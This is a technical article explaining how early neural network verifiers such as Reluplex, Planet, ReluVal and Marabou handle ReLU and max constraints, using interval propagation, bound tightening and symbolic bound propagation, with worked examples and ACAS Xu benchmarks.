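# Symbolic bound propagation and the handling of ReLU and max constraints in early neural network verifiers

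## What an early verifier was asked to decide

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a property the network should have there, and either proves the property for every input in the region or finds an input that breaks it. Testing can only find such an input, not prove the property, because a region of real numbers contains infinitely many points. Engineers had tested an airborne collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that this was too few to show that a neural network version has no faults between the simulated points. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups built verifiers that could prove such properties of networks with hundreds of neurons or more. All of them relied on tight lower and upper bounds on the value of every neuron.

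### The network as a list of constraints

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as a function that maps a vector x to f(Ax + b), where A is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector and f is the activation function. The network is the composition of these functions.

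The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its input x, a weighted sum, is called the pre-activation. Many image networks also contain max functions, y = max(x1, ..., xn), which output the largest value in a group of neurons. Convolutional layers need no separate treatment because they are weighted sums with shared weights.

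A verifier gives every neuron its own variables. Katz and colleagues use two for each ReLU, one for the pre-activation and one for the output. The network then becomes a set of linear equations for the weighted sums, plus a set of ReLU and max constraints. Values for the variables satisfy all of these exactly when they match what the network computes on some input.

ReLUs can replace max constraints. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the identity max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y, which can be nested for longer lists. But each use adds a ReLU, and in a strictly layered network it adds more than one. Bollig's network for the maximum of two numbers has three ReLUs because the second number must also pass through the ReLU layer, as ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural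 Networks*, kept max as a separate constraint to avoid this growth.

### The query and its two answers

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier has to decide whether some input in the region makes the outputs meet the condition. Usually the region is an input box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the condition is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold.

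The condition normally describes a violation of the property. To prove that an output never exceeds 20, the verifier searches for an input that pushes it above 20. If the verifier reports that no such input exists (UNSAT, for unsatisfiable), the property holds on the whole region. If it finds one (SAT), it returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network.

Some properties do not fit directly into one query, because a query is a list of inequalities that must all hold. Suppose an image classifier should keep its label when every pixel changes by at most some small δ. The property fails if *any* other label scores at least as high, which is an "or" of inequalities. One can run a separate query for each other label. Ehlers points out that one can instead add neurons to the network that combine the inequalities, so that a single added output is non-negative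 exactly when the combined condition holds.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. Liu and colleagues specify that a complete method never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they compute a set that contains all possible outputs and some impossible ones. If this set does not overlap the failure condition, the property is proved. If it does, the property may still hold, because the overlap may contain only outputs the network can never produce.

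Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their tool, Reluplex, are sound and complete, assuming exact arithmetic. The program, however, used floating-point numbers for speed, and they conceded that their safeguards against rounding error increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

### Why undecided ReLUs are expensive

If a network had only linear equations, a query would be a linear program, a problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time. Each ReLU breaks this, but in a mild way, since it consists of two linear pieces:

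- active: the pre-activation x is at least 0, and y = x;
- inactive: x is at most 0, and y = 0.

Once each ReLU is fixed to one of its linear pieces, the problem is a linear program again. But n ReLUs that could each be on either piece give up to 2^n combinations, and a proof that no bad input exists has to rule out all of them. For 300 ReLUs, that is up to about 10^90 combinations. A max constraint over k inputs has k cases, one for each input that might be the largest.

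Deciding a query is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues claimed the NP-completeness result, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains hard with just one layer. They also traced the difficulty to guessing the phase of each ReLU, active or inactive. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

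Bounds can reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check. Suppose it knows that a ReLU's pre-activation lies between l and u for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and the verifier can replace it with y = x. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. The ReLU remains undecided only if l is negative and u is positive. Each ReLU that the bounds settle halves the maximum number of cases, so settling twenty cuts it by a factor of about a million. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that for most networks, only a small proportion of the ReLUs are undecided on a given input range.

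A verifier treats a ReLU as undecided when the known bounds on its input allow both phases. If those bounds are looser than necessary, the verifier can split on a ReLU that never changes phase.

### Interval propagation and the dependency problem

Interval propagation needs the least computation of any method for getting bounds. It computes each neuron's range from the ranges of the neurons that feed it. Ehlers used it to get the initial bounds in his verifier. The method starts from the input box and goes through the network once, layer by layer, using three rules.

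1. For a weighted sum, the lower bound takes the lower end of every term with a positive weight and the upper end of every term with a negative weight, then adds the bias. The upper bound does the reverse.
2. For a ReLU, the range [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].
3. For a max, the new lower bound is the largest of the lower bounds, and the new upper bound is the largest of the upper bounds.

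The result is sound, meaning the true value always lies inside the computed range. But the range is often much too wide, because the first rule treats the terms of a sum as if they varied independently. In a network they rarely do, since they all depend on the same inputs.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the dependency problem with about the smallest possible example. One neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum, with x in [0, 1]. The sum is x, so the true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives [0, 2] for the first neuron and [−1, 0] for the second, and adding the ends gives [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second.

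The second example shows how loose bounds can leave a query undecided. A toy network for steering an aircraft takes a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5], and outputs (2x + 3y) − (x + y), which must stay below 20. The neurons 2x + 3y and x + y have ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11], so interval propagation gives [0, 22] for the output and cannot exclude a violation. The property does hold, because the output equals x + 2y, which stays within [6, 16].

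### A small example network

The following network is small enough to work through by hand and has the same defect one layer deeper, where it affects a ReLU. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and three ReLUs:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- s = h1 + h2
- r = ReLU(3.5 − s)

Take r as the output, and ask whether some input in the box makes r equal to 0.

| Quantity | Interval propagation | True range |
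|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| s | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| 3.5 − s | [−0.5, 3.5] | [1.5, 3.5] |
| r | [0, 3.5] | [1.5, 3.5] |

Interval propagation gives exact bounds until the addition, where it adds the separate maxima of h1 and h2 and gets an upper bound of 4 for s. These maxima can't occur together. For h1 to reach 2, both inputs must be 1, which makes h2 equal 0. For h2 to reach 2, x1 must be 1 and x2 must be −1, which makes h1 equal 0. More generally, s is always the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, so it never exceeds 2 in the box.

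The overestimate leaves the phase of the third ReLU, r, undecided. Its pre-activation 3.5 − s is actually never below 1.5, so r is active on the whole box and the answer to the query is no. But the computed bounds allow the pre-activation to fall to −0.5, so the verifier can't yet answer the query and has up to eight combinations of phases to check instead of four. A modestly tighter bound on s would avoid this, since any proof that s is at most 3.5 fixes r as active. One way to get such a proof is to carry linear expressions of the inputs through the network instead of only numeric bounds.

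### The ACAS Xu networks

Most of the early tools were tried on the same real application, ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. One design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored using 45 small networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

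Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right, and the action with the lowest score is the recommended one.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. One is that the network does not recommend "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The input box for this property puts the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying fast. A counterexample is an input in this box for which the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores, a condition written as four linear inequalities. The property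 applied to 42 of the networks, and Reluplex proved that none of them has a counterexample.

Other properties did not hold. For one, about what follows a "weak left" advisory when vertical separation is large, Reluplex found a counterexample that confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, which the property had not allowed for. A verifier checks a property only as written, so whether the property is the right one has to be judged separately.

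ACAS Xu is an unusual benchmark because its networks have only five inputs, while an image network has hundreds or thousands. This favours methods that cut the input box into smaller boxes. Wang and colleagues say in their paper on Neurify that the efficiency of such methods drops drastically as the number of inputs grows.

### The tools, by date

- Reluplex (2017), by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, so that it can repair violated ReLU constraints during the search and split a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail.
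- Planet (2017), by Ehlers, combines a SAT solver, a program for Boolean formulas, which chooses phases for the ReLU and max constraints, with a linear approximation of the whole network that rules out impossible choices.
- ReluVal (2018), by Wang and colleagues, uses no solver at all and propagates intervals that keep linear expressions of the inputs where possible, bisecting the input box when the result is too loose.
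- Neurify (2018), from the same group at Columbia University, puts linear bounds in place of undecided ReLUs and then calls a linear solver to refine the ones with most influence on the output.
- Marabou (2019), the successor to Reluplex, has its own simplex solver, accepts max constraints as well as ReLUs, and tightens bounds both from single constraints and from the structure of the whole network.

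## Handling ReLU and max constraints one at a time

Reluplex delays case splits instead of listing all combinations of phases in advance. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this delay as the main idea of Reluplex. As a result, many ReLUs never need to be split.

### Repairing ReLUs with simplex

The simplex method keeps a value for every variable and changes these values until all of them lie within their bounds. It stores the linear equations in a tableau, where each equation expresses one variable (a basic variable) in terms of the others (non-basic variables). The program can change a non-basic variable directly, and then recalculates the basic variables from the equations. To change a basic variable directly, it first pivots, which means solving that variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables so that the two swap roles. If a basic variable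 is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move in the direction that would help without leaving its own bounds, the linear constraints cannot all be satisfied.

Reluplex adds a variable for each network equation to measure the error in that equation, and sets the variable's lower and upper bounds to 0. When an equation is violated, its variable is outside these bounds, which simplex can already fix.

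Simplex allows variables to temporarily violate their bounds, and Reluplex also allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its pre-activation. Reluplex first brings all variables within their bounds. It then picks a ReLU whose output and pre-activation are inconsistent and changes one of the two values. This may push other variables out of bounds, so simplex runs again.

Katz and colleagues work through an example network with one input x and two ReLUs. The pre-activations are p1 = x and p2 = −x, the ReLU outputs are h1 and h2, and the network's output is z = h1 + h2. The query is whether some x in [0, 1] puts z in [0.5, 1].

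| Change | x | p1 | h1 | p2 | h2 | z | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z is below 0.5 |
| raise z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z ≠ h1 + h2 |
| raise h1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 ≠ ReLU(p1) |
| raise p1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p1 ≠ x |
| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p2 ≠ −x |
| lower p2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

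The search ends at x = 0.5 without splitting anything. Only one of the five changes, raising p1, repaired a ReLU. The other four were ordinary simplex steps, and the second ReLU never needed a repair.

Repairs can also repeat endlessly, with each one undoing the last. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the ReLU when the count reaches five, a limit Katz and colleagues found by trial. The limit guarantees that the search ends if simplex uses one of the known pivoting rules under which it always finishes, because each ReLU can be repaired only a fixed number of times before a split sets its phase for that branch.

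On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, the deepest nesting of splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest. Lazy repairs and bound tightening therefore both limited the nesting, and these figures don't separate their effects. The total number of splits could still be large, with one property requiring about 1.5 million over 41 networks.

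The Reluplex paper also compares Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Two of the four SMT solvers (programs that combine a SAT solver with a solver for arithmetic) solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the other five, which all needed case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any query.

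This comparison probably makes Reluplex look better than it is. All eight queries had a solution, and a lazy search can stop as soon as it finds one. Gurobi's encoding of the ReLUs was also loose, because it used "a very large positive constant" instead of computed bounds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls tight formulations of ReLU and max critical to the performance of this kind of solver.

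### Marabou's main loop

The first version of Marabou kept this lazy search and extended it to max constraints. Its main loop has five steps, and on each pass the program carries out the first one that applies:

1. If it has repaired some ReLU or max constraint more than a set number of times, it splits that constraint.
2. If the problem has become contradictory, for example because a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, it undoes an earlier split and goes on to the next case. If there is no split to undo, it returns UNSAT.
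3. If a linear constraint is violated, it performs a simplex step.
4. If a ReLU or max constraint is violated, it tries to repair it.
5. Otherwise every constraint holds, and it returns SAT.

Because of this order, Marabou repairs a ReLU or max constraint only when all the linear constraints hold. It also tightens bounds between these steps, and heuristics determine when. This tightening is how it finds most contradictions in step 2 without a failed simplex step.

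An earlier split than the latest one can cause a contradiction. Katz and colleagues give an example of eight nested splits in which the fifth causes a contradiction that the verifier detects only after the eighth. The verifier can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits together, because no choice of phase in those three would have removed the contradiction. SAT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis, and Reluplex uses it too.

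### The four operations of a constraint

Nothing in the main loop is specific to ReLU or max. Marabou's code for each constraint type has to provide four operations, and the loop calls these:

- **Test whether the current values satisfy the constraint.** For y = ReLU(x), the values x = 3 and y = 3 pass, while x = −5 and y = 3 fail.
- **Propose repairs.** For x = −5 and y = 3, the program can set x to 3 or y to 0.
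- **List the case splits.** For y = max(x1, x2), the cases are (y = x1 and x1 ≥ x2) and (y = x2 and x2 ≥ x1).
- **Report implied bounds.** For y = ReLU(x) with x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 7, the constraint implies y ≤ 5.

Setting x to 3 or y to 0 would satisfy the ReLU, but either change may break a linear equation elsewhere. The program can't tell in advance which change will cause fewer problems, so it has to guess. If y is negative, however, no value of x can produce it, so the program has to change y.

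Splits, unlike repairs, must not lose any solutions. The two cases for max overlap when x1 = x2, but this is harmless because each solution only needs to appear in at least one case. For a max over more than two inputs, case i consists of y = xi and the inequalities xi ≥ xj for every other input xj. The original query has a solution if any case does, and is UNSAT if none does.

This is why the first Marabou accepted only piecewise-linear functions. The absolute value would fit, with the cases (x ≥ 0 and y = x) and (x ≤ 0 and y = −x). A smooth function such as the sigmoid would not, because no finite list of linear cases reproduces it exactly. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with more than ten constraint types and separate methods for functions that aren't piecewise linear. That version adds auxiliary variables beforehand so that a split only changes variable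 bounds.

### Planet's search over phases

Planet commits to phases and then checks whether any values fit them, whereas Reluplex looks for values first and commits to a phase only when repairs fail.

The SAT solver in Ehlers's verifier Planet chooses a phase for each ReLU and the largest input for each max function. After some of these choices, Planet solves a linear program combining the network's linear equations, the chosen phases and a linear approximation of every undecided ReLU and max. If this program has no solution, the remaining choices cannot be made in a way that satisfies all the constraints. Conflict analysis then finds a combination of phases to exclude from the rest of the search. Planet also infers further phases from those already chosen, much as a SAT solver deduces the values of some variables from others.

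*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares Planet and Reluplex. Planet's linear approximation is tighter than the one implicit in Reluplex, so Planet can reject a partial choice of phases sooner. But Reluplex can stop early if its repairs happen to reach a solution while most phases are still open, and Planet has no equivalent. Planet's approach should therefore help more on queries with no solution and Reluplex's more on queries that have one, though how far this holds must depend on the network. On a toy network in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Planet's linear approximation gives bounds tight enough to prove the property before the SAT solver starts.

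Wu and colleagues report that Marabou has since replaced Reluplex with a procedure called DeepSoI as its default. At each point of the search, DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate all the ReLU and max constraints. It then tries to reduce this total, partly by random moves, while staying within a linear relaxation of the constraints. A total of zero means the values solve the query. Reluplex repairs one constraint at a time and has no such measure of whether the whole assignment is improving. DeepSoI consistently did better in their tests.

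### Bounds from a single ReLU

Each of these searches gets shorter when bounds determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. The simplest way to get such bounds is constraint-level tightening, which uses one constraint at a time. For y = ReLU(x), the rules are as follows.

| Known | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | y ≥ 0 | a ReLU never outputs a negative number |
| x ≥ l | y ≥ l | y is never smaller than x |
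| x ≤ u | y ≤ max(0, u) | a smaller input never gives a larger output |
| y ≤ u | x ≤ u | x is never larger than y |
| y ≥ l, with l > 0 | active, so x ≥ l | an inactive ReLU outputs 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | active, so y = x | definition of the active phase |
| x ≤ 0 | inactive, so y = 0 | definition of the inactive phase |

In Marabou's example, x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 7 give y ≤ 5. Similarly, x ≤ 7 and y ≤ 5 give x ≤ 5, so bounds also propagate backward, from output to input. Interval propagation only runs forward, because it starts from the input box and never uses the condition on the outputs.

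In backward reasoning, only a positive lower bound on y implies a lower bound on x. When y may be 0, x could be any negative number its own bounds allow, because the ReLU maps all of them to 0.

Applying these rules until the ranges for x and y stop changing gives the tightest ranges that a single ReLU constraint allows. Any remaining looseness comes from ignoring the other constraints.

Katz and colleagues describe another shortcut, which is not sound for proofs. If the lower bound on x is negative but extremely close to 0, the verifier can set the bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query. But this excludes values of x between the original bound and 0, so the original query may have a solution even if the verifier finds none.

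### Bounds from a single max

For y = max(x1, ..., xn), the forward rules are those of interval propagation. The lower bound of y is the largest of the inputs' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the largest of their upper bounds. Going backward, the upper bound of y is also an upper bound for every input, because no input exceeds y.

The verifier can also drop an input to a max constraint if the input's upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives the reason as a chain of inequalities: the maximum y is at least the largest lower bound, which is at least the input's upper bound, which is at least the input itself. The dropped input can at most tie with another input for the maximum, so removing it doesn't change y. When only one input remains, the constraint becomes the linear equation y = xi.

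Suppose y is the maximum of three inputs with the ranges [1, 4], [2, 3] and [−1, 1.5]. The largest lower bound is 2 and the largest upper bound is 4, so y lies in [2, 4]. The third input is at most 1.5 and the second is at least 2, so the third can't be the maximum. The verifier can drop it and split into two cases instead of three.

Suppose the search later finds that y ≤ 2.5. Neither remaining input can then exceed 2.5, so the range of the first shrinks from [1, 4] to [1, 2.5] and that of the second from [2, 3] to [2, 2.5]. The verifier can propagate these tighter bounds through the equations that produce the two inputs.

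If the search instead finds y ≥ 3.2, the second input can't be the maximum, because it never exceeds 3. The first input must be the maximum, so y = x1 and x1 ≥ 3.2. A bound of y ≥ 3 would not be enough, because the second input could be the maximum at exactly 3, with the first input below it.

The same bounds matter to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. The 2017 encoding gives each input xi a variable ai that is 0 or 1, requires exactly one of them to be 1, and adds two inequalities per input:

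- y ≥ xi
- y ≤ xi + (1 − ai)(Ui − li)

Here li is the lower bound of xi, and Ui is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If ai = 1, the inequalities force y = xi. If ai = 0, the second inequality excludes nothing. With the third input removed, the first input has l1 = 1 and U1 = 3, so its second inequality is y ≤ x1 + 2(1 − a1). Tighter bounds make the factor Ui − li smaller. This helps because the solver starts by letting each ai take fractional values, and a large factor then leaves y almost unconstrained.

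### Writing a max as ReLUs

Reluplex had no max constraint, and Katz and colleagues left max-pooling layers to future work. (These layers take the maximum over small windows of neighbouring neurons.) To run Reluplex on such networks, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* uses the same identity as Liu and colleagues:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

If a is larger than b, the ReLU adds the difference; otherwise it adds 0. Where b also has to pass through the ReLU layer, it can be written as l + ReLU(b − l), where l is a known lower bound on b. This second ReLU adds no cases because b − l is never negative, so it is active from the start.

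Each use of the identity merges two values into one, so a max over n inputs needs n − 1 ReLUs that may be undecided, not counting any that only pass a value along. A 2 × 2 window has four inputs and needs three ReLUs, which gives up to eight combinations of phases, compared with four cases for a native max constraint. A 3 × 3 window has up to 256 combinations, compared with nine cases. A lazy search won't visit all 256, but many of them differ only in comparisons between inputs that are not the maximum.

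The rewriting also loosens bounds. Take a in [1, 4] and b in [2, 3], the two inputs that remained above. The difference a − b lies in [−2, 2] and its ReLU in [0, 2], so adding b gives [2, 5]. The max constraint gives [2, 4] directly. The rewritten bound is looser because b appears twice in the formula, which is the dependency problem again. Exchanging a and b gives an even looser bound, [1, 6].

### Bounds from linear equations

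Constraint-level tightening also uses the network's weighted sums. If x = y + z, y ≥ 1 and z ≥ 1, then x ≥ 2, which improves on an earlier bound of x ≥ 0. Interval propagation applies the same rule, but only from the inputs of a sum to its output. A verifier can also solve the equation for any of its variables. For example, y = x − z, so if x ≤ 5 and z ≥ 1, then y ≤ 4.

This and the backward ReLU rules are enough to determine whether r can be 0 in the example network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), s = h1 + h2 and r = ReLU(3.5 − s).

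1. If r = 0, its pre-activation 3.5 − s is at most 0, so s ≥ 3.5.
2. Neither h1 nor h2 exceeds 2, so each must be at least 1.5.
3. Both are positive, so both ReLUs are active, with x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5.
4. Since x1 ≤ 1, the first inequality gives x2 ≥ 0.5 and the second gives x2 ≤ −0.5, a contradiction.

The verifier returns UNSAT without splitting. But the argument depended on the query, which pushed s up to 3.5. If r instead feeds further layers and the query concerns a later output, nothing forces s up, its upper bound stays at 4, and r remains undecided although it is always active. If the verifier splits on r, the four steps above immediately refute the inactive case, so one such ReLU takes little work. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, the verifier may have to repeat similar work in many branches.

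The upper bound of 4 comes from ignoring that h1 and h2 share their inputs. Simplex can recover some of this information because pivoting substitutes equations into one another. Let a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2 and t = a + b. Bounding each equation separately gives t in [−4, 4]. After pivoting, the tableau may contain the row t = 2·x1, which gives t in [−2, 2]. The new row follows from the old ones, so its bounds are also sound.

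After every pivot, Reluplex tightens the bounds of the variable that has just become basic, and every few thousand pivots it tightens bounds using all the rows. Katz and colleagues note that simplex programs often use such tightening sparingly because it takes a lot of computation, but in Reluplex it eliminates enough ReLUs to make up for the time.

However, pivoting may never produce a useful row like t = 2·x1, because the program chooses pivots to repair the current values, not to tighten bounds. More seriously, substitution stops at an undecided ReLU. In the example network, no linear equation connects h1 with x1 + x2, or h2 with x1 − x2, until their phases are decided, so no sequence of pivots can express s in terms of the inputs. If both ReLUs become active, the row s = 2·x1 becomes available and lowers the upper bound on s from 4 to 2. Before that, a tighter bound on s requires linear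 expressions that hold in both phases of an undecided ReLU.

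## Carrying linear expressions through ReLU layers

ReluVal gives each neuron two linear expressions of the network's inputs, a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The neuron's true value lies between them at every point of the input box. These expressions are called symbolic bounds, and carrying them through the network layer by layer is called symbolic bound propagation. Wang and colleagues call their version symbolic interval propagation.

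Simplex can only substitute one equation into another, so it cannot carry an expression past an undecided ReLU. ReluVal has a rule for every ReLU, decided or not, and needs only one pass from the first layer to the last. Most of its weaknesses come from its crude rule for undecided ReLUs.

### Weighted sums

For an input xi, both expressions are simply xi. Now take a neuron that adds up earlier neurons with weights w1, w2, ... and a bias b, where the k-th earlier neuron has the expressions Lk and Uk. The new neuron's expressions are:

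- L = (sum of wk·Lk over the positive weights) + (sum of wk·Uk over the negative weights) + b
- U = (sum of wk·Uk over the positive weights) + (sum of wk·Lk over the negative weights) + b

When a weight is positive, a neuron's lower bound is used to compute the next layer's lower bound, and its upper bound to compute the upper. A negative weight swaps them, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For example, if a neuron lies between x1 and x1 + 2, then −3 times that neuron lies between −3·x1 − 6 and −3·x1.

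These are the rules of interval propagation with expressions in place of numbers. The gain comes from simplifying the result. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, point out that terms in the same input with opposite signs combine, so each input occurs only once in each expression and cannot take its lower limit in one place and its upper limit in another.

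The formulas in Wang and colleagues' paper leave out the biases. Liu and colleagues include them by storing each expression as a row with a coefficient for each input and a last entry for the constant, where the bias goes.

### From expressions to numbers

To find the phase of a ReLU, the verifier needs numeric bounds on the ReLU's input. It gets them by concretization, which replaces an expression with its minimum or maximum over the input box. For the minimum, the verifier sets every input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and every input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. For the maximum, it does the opposite. The result is exact because the inputs of a box vary independently.

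Liu and colleagues give this as a closed formula. Suppose the box has its centre at c and extends a distance ri to either side of it in input i, and let ai be the coefficient of input i. Then:

- minimum = value of the expression at c − sum of |ai|·ri
- maximum = value of the expression at c + sum of |ai|·ri

If x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5], then x + 2y equals 11 at the centre (5, 3). It can differ from 11 by at most 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times the half-width of its variable's interval, so it ranges over [6, 16].

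A neuron's numerical range runs from the minimum of L to the maximum of U.

### The three cases at a ReLU

When the verifier reaches a ReLU, it concretizes the two expressions for the pre-activation and then applies one of three rules.

1. **Inactive.** The maximum of U is at most 0. The output is always 0, so both expressions become 0.
2. **Active.** The minimum of L is at least 0. The ReLU changes nothing, so the verifier keeps both expressions.
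3. **Undecided.** Neither condition holds. L becomes 0. The verifier keeps U if the minimum of U is at least 0, and otherwise replaces U by its maximum, a constant.

The overview in Wang and colleagues' paper describes replacing both bounds of such a neuron with numbers. However, their pseudocode keeps the upper bound as an expression where possible, as does Liu and colleagues' version.

The test on U in the third case has to use its minimum. In the example network, the pre-activation of h1 is x1 + x2, which ranges over [−2, 2]. At the point (−1, −1) it equals −2, but the ReLU outputs 0 there, so x1 + x2 is not an upper bound on h1. A verifier that checked only the maximum of 2 would keep the expression anyway. It would keep x1 − x2 for h2 in the same way and get 2·x1 as an upper expression for s. The maximum of 2·x1 is 2, which is also the true maximum of s, so the mistake might go unnoticed.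 But if a later neuron computed s − 2·x1, the verifier would wrongly conclude that it is never positive, when at (−1, 0) it equals 2.

The rule is easy to prove. The new upper expression must be at least 0 and at least the pre-activation at every point of the box, since the ReLU outputs the larger of the two. U is never below the pre-activation. If the minimum of U is at least 0, U meets both requirements unchanged. If its minimum is negative, the verifier uses the maximum of U instead. This constant is positive, since otherwise the ReLU would be inactive, and it is at least as large as U everywhere.

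0 is always a sound lower bound, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Keeping L would also be sound, since the pre-activation never exceeds the ReLU's output. ReluVal uses 0 for a reason other than soundness, given in the comparison with intervals below.

### When an undecided ReLU keeps its upper expression

In the first layer, the lower bound L and the upper bound U are the same linear expression. If its minimum is negative and its maximum is positive, the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier replaces L with 0 and U with that maximum. The verifier can keep U for an undecided ReLU only in later layers, where L and U may differ.

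A small addition to the example network shows this. Let g = ReLU(x1 + 1.5), which is always active because x1 is at least −1, and let t = ReLU(g − 2·h1). The bounds of h1 are 0 and 2, so the pre-activation of t has L = x1 − 2.5 and U = x1 + 1.5. These give the range [−3.5, 2.5], which leaves t undecided, and both phases do occur. But the minimum of U is 0.5, so t keeps x1 + 1.5 as its upper expression.

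Suppose the next neuron computes t − g. Its upper expression is (x1 + 1.5) − (x1 + 1.5) = 0 and its lower expression is −x1 − 1.5, so the computed range is [−2.5, 0], which matches the true range. Interval propagation subtracts [0.5, 2.5] from [0, 2.5] and gets [−2.5, 2].

The verifier replaces the whole expression U with a constant if its minimum is even slightly negative. If U had been x1 + 0.9, for example, its minimum would have been −0.1, and the verifier would have replaced it with 1.9, losing x1. Wang and colleagues note in their paper on Neurify that this replacement, called concretization, can raise the upper bound of a ReLU by as much as the maximum of U. The error is that large where U is 0 or less, because the ReLU outputs 0 there.

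### ReluVal's own example

ReluVal's toy steering network, whose output (2x + 3y) − (x + y) must stay below 20, never meets the third case.

1. The first hidden neuron has L = U = 2x + 3y, with range [11, 27]. The minimum is positive, so the ReLU is active and keeps the expression.
2. The second has L = U = x + y, with range [5, 11]. It is active too.
3. The output has weights 1 and −1. Its upper expression is U of the first neuron minus L of the second, (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. The lower expression is the same.
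4. Concretizing x + 2y gives [6, 16], which proves the property.

Interval propagation, which subtracts the two numerical ranges instead of the expressions, gave only [0, 22].

When the verifier switches from expressions to numbers therefore matters a lot, including at the outputs. Liu and colleagues describe ReluVal as ending with a separate range for each output, but many properties compare outputs. Suppose the two hidden neurons above were the outputs, and the property was that the first is always larger. Their ranges, [11, 27] and [5, 11], meet at 11, so they do not prove the property. Subtracting the expressions first gives x + 2y, which is at least 6, so the property holds. Neurify does this by combining the output expressions according to the property before it looks for the maximum.

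### The example network

The example network is much less favourable, because both ReLUs in its first layer are undecided.

| Quantity | Lower expression | Upper expression | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| h1 | 0 | 2 | [0, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| h2 | 0 | 2 | [0, 2] |
| s | 0 | 4 | [0, 4] |
| 3.5 − s | −0.5 | 3.5 | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| r | 0 | 3.5 | [0, 3.5] |

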